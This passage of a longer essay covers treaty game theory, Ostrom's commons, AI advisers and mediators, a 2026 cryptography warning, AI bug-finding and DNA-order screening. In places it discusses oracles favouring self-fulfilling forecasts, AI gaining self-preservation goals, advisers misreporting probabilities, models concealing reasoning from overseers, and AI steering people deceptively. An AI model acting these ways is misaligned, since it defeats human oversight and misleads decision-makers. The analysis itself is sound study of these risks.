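If all ten countries belong, each gains 20,000, but a country that left would gain 32,600 instead. The other nine would respond by cutting their effort from 400 to 360 each, which reduces the leaver's gain, but by much less than it benefits from doing so little itself. Countries do better by leaving until only three members remain. A member of a four-country treaty gains 5,600 and would gain 6,200 outside it, while a member of a three-country treaty gains 4,600 and would do no better outside. The three-country treaty is therefore stable, but it achieves only 12 per cent of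 what full cooperation would add.

Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them. But when there are many countries, a large treaty is stable in this model only if cooperation adds very little to what countries would have done anyway.

Negotiators can get everyone to sign by asking for less. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes a choice between "narrow but deep" treaties and "broad but shallow" ones. In a shallow treaty, members free ride by all doing too little. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, perhaps because they promised only what they were willing to do.

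Threats of harsher punishment are hard to believe because punishing a country usually hurts the punishers too. Game theorists have shown that when parties deal with each other repeatedly and are patient enough, the prospect of future retaliation can sustain full cooperation. Barrett replies that states can renegotiate after a violation. The injured states may prefer a new deal to a long punishment that hurts them too, and the violator knows this. When parties can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible among three or more of them.

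He treats the ozone treaty as an exception that depended on special conditions. Its members had their own reason to restrict trade, because production of the banned chemicals would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. Rich members also paid developing countries' compliance costs, so the treaty relied on inducements as well as pressure.

Barrett's example fits some catastrophes better than others. It assumes that each extra unit of effort is worth the same, whereas an outbreak has a threshold. If states knew that one more country's vaccinations would end a pandemic, that country would have a strong reason to vaccinate. With the ten virus stocks, each state wants to guard its own stock as long as the others do. Reassurance may be enough in cases like these. Barrett's result is most worrying where each state would rather stay out whatever the others do, as with an expensive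 limit on AI development that slows down only those who accept it.

### Communities that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who had escaped this kind of trap. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) argued that users have managed shared resources for thousands of years, often without privatisation or government control. It was responding to the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who had argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will inevitably ruin it without one or the other.

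One of their examples is irrigation in Nepal, where researchers compared 97 farmer-run systems with 21 government-owned ones. At the far end of the canals, farmers on the farmer-run systems got the equivalent of 2.4 full growing seasons a year from their land, against 1.8 on the government systems. The government's canals had modern concrete and steel, while the farmers had built theirs from mud, stone and trees. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the system, the slope of the land, differences in income and other sources of water.

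Another comparison comes from a grassland that spans Russia, China and Mongolia. About three-quarters of the pasture had degraded in Russia and more than a third in China, but only a tenth in Mongolia, where herders had kept their traditional shared arrangements. This evidence is weaker, because the countries differ in many other ways.

Ostrom and her colleagues think self-government is most likely when people depend on the resource for their living, have reliable information about its condition, and are free to make their own rules. It also helps if they already have some trust in each other and can easily monitor each other. Many people will cooperate once they know that free riders won't exploit them, so cooperation can spread if there are not too many free riders at the start.

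But these communities do punish people who break the rules. Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences are one of Ostrom's eight design principles for managing shared resources, and national governments often help by recognising local rules. Her evidence casts more doubt on the need for an outside ruler than on the need for enforcement.

It is also unclear how far the evidence applies to the whole world. McGinnis and Ostrom (1996), in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, argued that it is relevant because local and international problems have a similar logic. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, agreed that most of the principles apply globally with changes, but found that global conditions are very different. A village's herders number at most a few thousand, share a culture and suffer from their own overgrazing. Global problems involve millions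 or billions of people, and much of the harm falls on people far away or in future generations. The world also has no clear boundary between members and outsiders.

The most serious difference for catastrophes may be the lack of room for error. Villages can try different rules and copy whichever work, and one village's mistake doesn't harm the others. But nobody can learn by trial and error how to prevent a pandemic that kills billions. Ostrom and her colleagues add that governments join treaties voluntarily, so a government can hold out for special privileges before joining.

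### What AI changes

AI could relax some of these conditions. Ostrom and her colleagues had already noticed that tracking devices and the internet let large groups monitor one another and coordinate. An AI that translates safety reports, explains them to non-specialists and finds problems in them could make monitoring and coordination much easier.

Cheaper protection helps even without an agreement. In Barrett's example, halving the cost of effort would double the total gain without a treaty from 38,000 to 76,000, which is more than the stable treaty achieved at the old cost. But the stable treaty would still have only three members, and the gains countries miss by not cooperating fully would also double. The problem disappears only where protection becomes so cheap that each party would buy enough of it out of self-interest. A hospital that would not pay $100,000 for a defence that saves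 it $30,000 might pay $20,000, and its patients and suppliers would benefit too.

AI might also find better deals. One state may join a biosafety agreement in return for vaccines, and another in return for laboratory equipment. An AI that understood the interests of 190 governments could look for packages that leave all of them better off. But Barrett argues that payments alone do almost nothing to increase the cooperation that states can sustain, because someone still has to make the rich countries pay. In the ozone treaty, payments to developing countries mostly replaced the problem of cutting rich countries' emissions with the problem of getting rich countries to fund the payments. Better bargaining tools could also help a holdout work out the most it can demand for joining.

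AI may make the largest difference to best-shot goods. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the economist Mancur Olson's idea of "privileged groups", parties that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever anyone else does. If a vaccine costs $10 billion to develop and is worth $4 billion to the country that needs it most, no country will pay for it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1 billion, several countries might each be willing to pay for it alone.

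The same abilities could help more people make pathogens, which would raise the total risk just as adding laboratories does. A good enough best shot could make up for some of this by making each failure to stop a pathogen maker less disastrous. For example, one laboratory's vaccine could stop the spread of a pathogen with an R0 of 3 if it arrived in time and achieved 67 per cent effective coverage. But the laboratory, or the government that controls it, could decide who gets the vaccine first and on what terms.

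## AI that only advises

A laboratory that controls a vaccine has power over everyone who needs it. An AI that only advises seems to have much less power, because people can ignore its advice.

Suppose a hospital reports 40 cases of an unknown illness. The AI takes in evidence such as patient records, genetic sequences and travel data. It then forecasts how the outbreak will develop if officials do nothing, trace contacts or close the airport. It sends the health ministry a warning and a recommended plan, and the minister decides whether to follow the plan.

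A minister who wants to keep expected losses low should take a precaution when

p × L > C,

where p is the chance of the disaster, L is the loss the precaution would prevent and C is its cost. If an epidemic has a 7 per cent chance of happening and contact tracing would prevent a loss of $50 billion, tracing is worth anything up to $3.5 billion. An AI can help estimate all three numbers. How to weigh deaths against closed airports is also a moral question, and most people would want someone who answers to the public to settle it.

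Good forecasts could also help parties who would cooperate if they knew more about each other. Forethought suggests that an AI with a strong forecasting record could help rivals agree on what to expect, provided they trust it enough. For the ten states with virus stocks, a believable forecast that the others will guard theirs might be enough reassurance.

Forethought also proposes AI that checks facts and rates how truthful other AI systems are. Another proposed tool would review everything an organisation knows whenever new information arrives, and flag where its strategy may need rethinking. For example, if a ministry's pandemic plan relied on one vaccine factory, the tool would alert the ministry at once to news that the factory had lost a supplier. Forethought thinks developing such tools even slightly sooner could matter a lot if they then arrive before the dangerous abilities they guard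 against.

### Oracles and Scientist AI

The simplest design is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Its answers affect the world through the people who read them. If an oracle forecasts a run on a bank, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause one. An oracle whose training rewards accuracy could therefore learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts.

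Armstrong later proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. A random device erases a small share of the answers before anyone reads them, and only those answers count towards the oracle's training reward. An unread answer can't affect the outcome it predicts, so the oracle gains no reward by trying to influence its readers. The design suits warnings fairly well, because each answer describes what will happen if nobody hears it. But the answer doesn't describe what will happen once a minister acts, and nobody would want the device to erase a real warning of a pandemic. Developers would have to train the system on less important questions and hope that its good behaviour carried over to the important ones.

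The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, proposed a more ambitious design with several colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without having goals in it. One part would produce theories that explain the evidence, and another would answer questions by weighing up what all those theories imply:

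P(answer) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory given the evidence) × P(answer given the theory).

In the hospital example, suppose the evidence makes contaminated food 90 per cent likely and a new virus 10 per cent. The chance of an epidemic is 1 per cent if the cause is food and 60 per cent if it is a virus. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7 per cent. An adviser that considered only the most likely cause would report 1 per cent, and the ministry might do nothing.

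Bengio and his colleagues worry that AI trained to imitate or please people can pick up goals of its own, such as preserving itself. They hope that a system trained only to explain and predict would not. They would also use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high, which goes beyond advising.

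A user could turn an AI adviser into an agent with a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the best next step and carries out the answer. People in a hurry would have a strong reason to do this, since an AI that acts is usually faster than one that waits for someone to read its advice. Owners who want the system to remain advisory would therefore have to prevent such use.

### How accurate the forecasts are

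Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the forecast probability, square the result and average over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this score in ForecastBench, which asks AI models about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In 2024 it gave 200 of the questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters beat every model. In October 2025 results, adjusted for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models had already overtaken the public. Extending the trend, the institute projected that models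 would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. Today's best models are much newer than GPT-4.5, so they may well have caught up on questions of this kind.

Forecasting skill is harder to measure for catastrophes because they are so rare. If a disaster has a true chance of 0.1 per cent a year, and one adviser gives that figure while another says 1 per cent, the expected difference between their Brier scores is (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. That is about 250 times smaller than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. A government could not tell the two advisers apart from their scores in any reasonable time, yet the higher estimate would justify spending ten times as much on prevention. A strong record on elections and prices is some reason to trust an AI about pandemics, but a much weaker one than a strong record on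 pandemics would be.

### AI as a mediator

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Google DeepMind researchers built an AI mediator for this problem, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Small groups in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member wrote down an opinion, and the AI drafted several statements that might represent the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose one. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it. More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators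 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's.

The human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, so the 56 per cent figure may overstate how well the AI did. The system did not check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. In one later, more ambitious design, an AI would interview up to 300 people separately, suggest next steps and revise them until people stopped objecting.

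Mediating between governments would be harder than mediating between volunteers, because governments have more to gain from lying to the mediator. A state that could accept 20 inspections a year might say it could accept only five. The same problem arises in a simple sale. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if buyer and seller each know privately what the item is worth to them, and either might value it more, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. In the standard textbook case, even the best procedure loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains. A cleverer mediator cannot avoid this loss unless it can find out what the parties are hiding. Automated negotiation between AI delegates would face the same limit.

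### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The cryptographic flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found are a good test of whether warnings can work without the authority to enforce them, because neither company could make anyone respond and a remedy already existed. That remedy, post-quantum cryptography, is designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone builds a powerful enough one.

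Governments were already planning the switch to post-quantum cryptography. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed it up. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out which standards organisations should drop and which they should adopt. Federal agencies had until 2031 to switch (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026). In August more than 100 companies had issued a broader warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

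Anthropic had published its earlier findings. Its researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. On 30 November the company also published research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged this research interesting but harmless to current systems.

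The December findings do affect cryptography in use, so the two companies were more secretive. They reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged everyone who runs national security systems to speed up the switch immediately. It told them to list where they rely on vulnerable cryptography, assess the risks and start replacing it. Devices deserve early attention because their built-in code can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Waiting is also risky even if nobody can exploit the flaws yet, because adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

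In a joint statement with two other US agencies, the NSA added that it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A cryptographer quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning from the agency "quite rare". The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

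Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

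Withholding the details may have kept attackers from using them, but it also made the warning harder to follow. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government has said which standards have the flaws, or whether the flaws weaken those standards or break them completely. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects some of the guesses other people have made. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, whose staff had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the switch a strategic priority rather than an emergency. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard that one widely used method was "broken", though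 he noted that cryptographers use that word in a special sense.

A system administrator could not easily tell from all this whether to act this week or this year. For *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) consulted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* (2026) reported much the same advice. Soghoian worries that a hasty upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing the millennium bug, could take important systems down. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the flaws and kept them secret to exploit them. Outsiders cannot answer that, and people will be less willing to listen to an adviser they suspect of doing this.

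The response so far is a mixture of promises and existing rules:

| Who | Response by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027 |
| Eight large technology companies, including these two | Endorsed the US guidance without giving a joint deadline |
| US national security systems | Already faced a deadline of 1 January, and now have advice to speed up |
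| US standards institute (NIST) | Urged faster migration and promised an earlier date for retiring the old standards |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems |

The eight companies gave their endorsement in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the January deadline. NIST (2026) also said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's technology chief, said of its deadlines, "These aren't optional." So where governments can give orders, they have not relied on advice alone.

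About 70 per cent of UK internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse expects people who use reputable services and automatic updates to get the stronger protection without doing anything. A warning about software may therefore need to persuade only a few large suppliers, who can protect millions of people by changing a default. But traffic is a poor measure of danger, because a power station's control system sends far less data than a video service and may run on hardware that nobody can update.

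Most of that 70 per cent must also have come from work that began before the warning. Nobody has published figures on how many organisations changed their plans because of it, and a few days is too short to judge. Nobody knows whether an attacker has found the same flaws. Either way, cryptography now changes faster than organisations are used to, and they should prepare to keep pace, according to *Cryptographic agility* (2026) by the British agency NCSC.

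### Correct warnings that people ignore

The cryptography warning had several advantages: it came from the companies that made the discovery, two governments backed it, and the remedy was ready. People with far more at stake have ignored other correct warnings. In 1941 Stalin received many reports that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union, some from his own spies, and dismissed them as provocation or error. In 1986 engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather because they feared its rubber seals would fail. Managers overruled them, and the seven crew members died.

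Stalin distrusted his sources, and the shuttle managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule, so a better forecast might not have changed either decision. AI could help a little by presenting the evidence more clearly or sending the same warning to many people at once, so that no single official could suppress it. But it could not give a leader a reason to care about people the leader is willing to sacrifice.

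Officials can also get into the habit of ignoring warnings. When an AI correctly puts the chance of an epidemic at 7 per cent, there is no epidemic 93 times in 100. A minister who responded to five such warnings would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing no epidemic after any of them. She would have spent billions each time, and her opponents would say she had wasted the money. Successful precautions add to this impression, because an outbreak that officials stop early looks much like one that was never going to spread.

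Asking several AI advisers offers less protection when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three advisers each miss 10 per cent of real threats and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one threat in 1,000. If they share every blind spot, all three will miss one in ten. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Three governments that consulted three companies' models could therefore take the models' agreement as confirmation when it was mostly a shared mistake. AI mediators have the same weakness. If most of them ran on one model that slightly favoured one side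 of a dispute, most of them would favour that side.

### When advice becomes control

People can also listen to an AI adviser too much. Recent experiments suggest that AI systems are already very persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when told how to argue. The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims, but the techniques that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate.

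Politics may be a special case, since people lose nothing right away by changing their minds. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers on a quiz while either a person or an AI model tried to steer them towards a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded, but the AI persuaded more people towards both right and wrong answers. Quiz takers' accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when the AI steered them honestly and fell by about 15 when it steered them deceptively.

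These were short conversations between strangers and 2025 models, and a ministry has its own experts who can argue back. But a ministry might consult the same AI every day for years, and its experts might gradually lose the ability to disagree. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors in four Polish clinics who had begun to use AI to find growths during bowel examinations. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

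Officials also have a personal reason to defer to the AI. An official who follows its advice can blame the AI if the decision turns out to be wrong, but has no such excuse after overruling it. An AI could end up making most of a government's decisions this way, even if nobody gave it authority and it manipulated no one.

To see whether officials are still making the decisions, it is more useful to check how often they reject an AI's bad advice. Their overall acceptance rate does not show this, since good advice deserves acceptance. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations and five are wrong. Officials who catch four of the five are still in charge, but if they accept all 100, they have added nothing and the AI is in effect deciding. A ministry could measure this by putting deliberate mistakes into training exercises and counting how many its staff notice.

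### Checking the adviser

Catching mistakes is harder if the adviser is hiding something. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. They increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and when asked, they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

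This matters even for a system that cannot act, because an adviser needs no authority to do harm. Suppose contact tracing would cost $2 billion and prevent a $50 billion loss in an epidemic, so that it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an epidemic is above 4 per cent. If an adviser estimated 7 per cent but reported 3 per cent, its users would wrongly decide against tracing. Usually no epidemic would follow, so the false figure would look like a good forecast. Bengio's design is partly meant to prevent this by having the system state its theories and probabilities openly, but users would still need a way to tell whether the stated probabilities were its actual estimates.

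Some advice can be checked directly. The July blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK is very easy to check, because it runs in a few hours and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check. A computer-checked proof would help, but a human expert would still have to check that it proved the right statement. Outsiders have neither code nor proof for the December findings, so they must rely on the companies and governments that have seen the findings. A forecast that a rival state will attack next month is harder still to check, because no code or proof can settle it before the month is over.

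## Protection that people and organisations choose to use

A software repair is easier to check than a forecast, because the software's owner can test the repair before installing it. AI that finds and repairs flaws is therefore one of the easier kinds of help to accept, and companies have offered a great deal of it since the spring of 2026. Contact-tracing apps and checks on DNA orders offer similar voluntary protection against pandemics. In each case, some people decline, and others accept but never do the work that would make them safer.

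### How AI repairs software

Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of 100 characters but never checks the name's length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control of the computer. An AI model looking for such flaws reads the code, finds where outside data enters and checks whether that data can reach the faulty line. It then tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy of the program, because a crash is much better evidence than a suspicion based on reading the code. If the copy crashes, the model writes a patch, which is a small change to the code. It then repeats the attack to check whether the patch blocks it, and runs the program's ordinary tests to check whether the patch has broken anything else.

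OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes roughly this sequence for the company's Codex Security tool. People still decide which findings to investigate and which patches to apply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the company's customers have the same control, and nothing ships without their approval.

Once the owner approves a patch, each organisation that runs the software still has to install it. An Anthropic model found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software that billions of devices use, and built an attack that would let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's website. wolfSSL's maintainers have released a patch, but a device with an old copy stays exposed until someone updates it, which may never happen for a cheap router.

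### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not yet willing to release to the public. By late May they had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two categories. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

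Mozilla could move quickly because it controls Firefox's code and employs engineers to work on it. Other companies that repair their own code have also been fast. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. OpenAI reports that human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed between March and June, and that automated checks judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. These totals are not comparable with Mozilla's, because a "finding" may be minor.

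Progress has been much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers, known as maintainers, look after much of it, and companies and governments depend on it heavily. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found there:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
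| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that went to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Findings that went to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws they had heard about, and fewer than 2 per cent of the possible flaws. The outside firms had also confirmed over 4,000 findings not yet sent to maintainers by that route. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report everything they confirm.

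Critics think even this record is too flattering. The security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one. The ledger had gained just 15 fixes since September, while total findings had grown by nearly 12,000 (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). In June, Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was getting patched and that Anthropic expected people to take its data on trust.

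The ledger probably understates the repairs. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic's own total was 421 patches, which means that total rose by 208 over the two months in which the ledger gained 15. VulnCheck has also traced 442 published flaw records to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully reconcile the figures, but on either count far more flaws have been found than fixed.

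Some of the findings are also less useful than they appear from the totals. Garrity compared ratings of the same flaws and found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers had given only 51.3 per cent those ratings. The outside firms' 94 per cent confirmation rate includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, while nine were still undecided. Experts have searched curl for flaws for years, so it may have few serious ones left, and other projects could benefit more from the same service. Even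 so, Stenberg had to sort through the reports himself.

### When the people doing the repairs are volunteers

Research cited by OpenAI found that in 94 per cent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the code added in a year. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give people a rest. Gascón (2026) notes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work for JavaScript. September was still a record month for the foundation, with 34 published flaws.

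The volunteers are entitled to stop, and nobody has the authority to make them continue. This problem differs from that of a holdout who wants to benefit without contributing. Most maintainers want their software to be safe, but even a free report takes them hours to deal with, and those hours are wasted if the report is wrong.

In October Anthropic started a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it. Nobody reviews the reports before they are sent, so they arrive sooner. By then the company had listed more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service is meant for important, established projects that already keep up with their serious reports (Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*). That is sensible, since a flood of unchecked reports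 would hurt a struggling project, but the service therefore does least for the projects most likely to be the weakest link.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays experts to check reports and patches before maintainers see them. More than 30 projects had agreed to join by June, and maintainers accepted dozens of patches from a first five-day sprint. In October the programme helped with critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. An outside research team found one of them using an OpenAI model, and the security company Wiz discovered the flaws independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that PHP's maintainers led the repair, while Cloudflare and others prepared protections before the flaws became public. Such protections can block attacks on a website before its owner updates it.

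The programmes seem to be increasing the supply of patches. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received fixes for more than 1,000 flaws in October alone. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave that figure in a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

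### Who installs the patches

Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not show how many users have installed them. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches examined flaws that attackers were exploiting in firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks. Organisations fully fixed about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine cited the credit-rating firm Moody's as saying that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Delay is also becoming more dangerous because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, as InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) explains.

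The WannaCry attack shows what can happen before organisations adopt the protection available to them. Microsoft released a free patch for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, WannaCry used that flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's technology body had told trusts to install the patch but had no power to make them. It had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

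Orders do seem to help. The US government publishes a list of security flaws that attackers are known to use. Its civilian agencies must fix them by set deadlines, while for everyone else the list is only advice. In 2024 the security-ratings firm Bitsight reported that federal agencies were 56 per cent more likely to meet the deadlines than other organisations. Some of that gap may come from differences in staff and equipment, but information alone can't explain it, because everyone gets the same list.

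Uptake of free government services is also low. The NCSC's Early Warning service alerts organisations to signs of an attack or an exposed weakness on their networks, and around 13,000 had enrolled by 2025. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so even if every member were a business, the service would reach fewer than one in a hundred of them. In the United States, the number of infrastructure organisations using the government's free scanning service doubled between August 2022 and August 2024, but only to about 7,800. These organisations matter more than the average firm, so the raw percentages exaggerate the gap in protection. Even so, Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that operators of critical infrastructure need to use the help on offer and invest much more.

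### The rise in attacks in late 2026

When Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had seen many more flaws discovered but no matching rise in attacks that used them. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers direct AI agents through break-ins using software originally written to help organisations test their own defences. They run it on cheap open models or on commercial models, using access bought from illegal resellers.

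The UK's cyber agency found that attackers using AI agents exploit familiar weaknesses. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they can now find in minutes a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's judgement that established good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen.

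This judgement is encouraging for voluntary defence, because organisations could adopt the measures without waiting for a new invention. But the NCSC had been recommending the same basic measures for years, and the attacks succeeded because many organisations had not taken them. The judgement also covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Today's attack tools are easy to detect, but the agency warns that later ones may not be. By 1 December it wanted organisations to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies, which would be hard for those that now take weeks or months.

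### How suppliers check DNA orders

Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. A researcher sends a company the sequence she wants, and the company makes the molecule and posts it to her. Somebody trying to make a dangerous virus might use the same service, so suppliers are well placed to check orders.

A careful supplier checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes for toxins and genes from dangerous viruses and bacteria. If it finds a match, an expert looks at the order, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether they work for a real institution and whether they have a plausible use for the material. A vaccine laboratory that orders part of a virus may only have to answer some questions, but the supplier should refuse a stranger who has no laboratory.

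Companies began to organise these checks themselves in 2009, when several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members promise to screen both orders and customers. The consortium estimates that they account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Because this figure measures capacity, not the number of suppliers, many small companies could be outside the scheme without lowering the figure much.

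Members have some selfish reasons to take part, since no company wants to have supplied a bioterrorist. But screening costs money and slows deliveries, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster, and most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy DNA. Non-profit groups now give away screening software, which removes part of the cost, but companies still have to pay experts to review the matches.

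The checks have also performed badly in at least one test. For *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt asked 38 suppliers for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, in a form that was harmless, and 36 of them shipped it. The shipments were legal, and some suppliers may have improved since, but a supplier that says it screens may still give little protection.

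### Repairing the screening software

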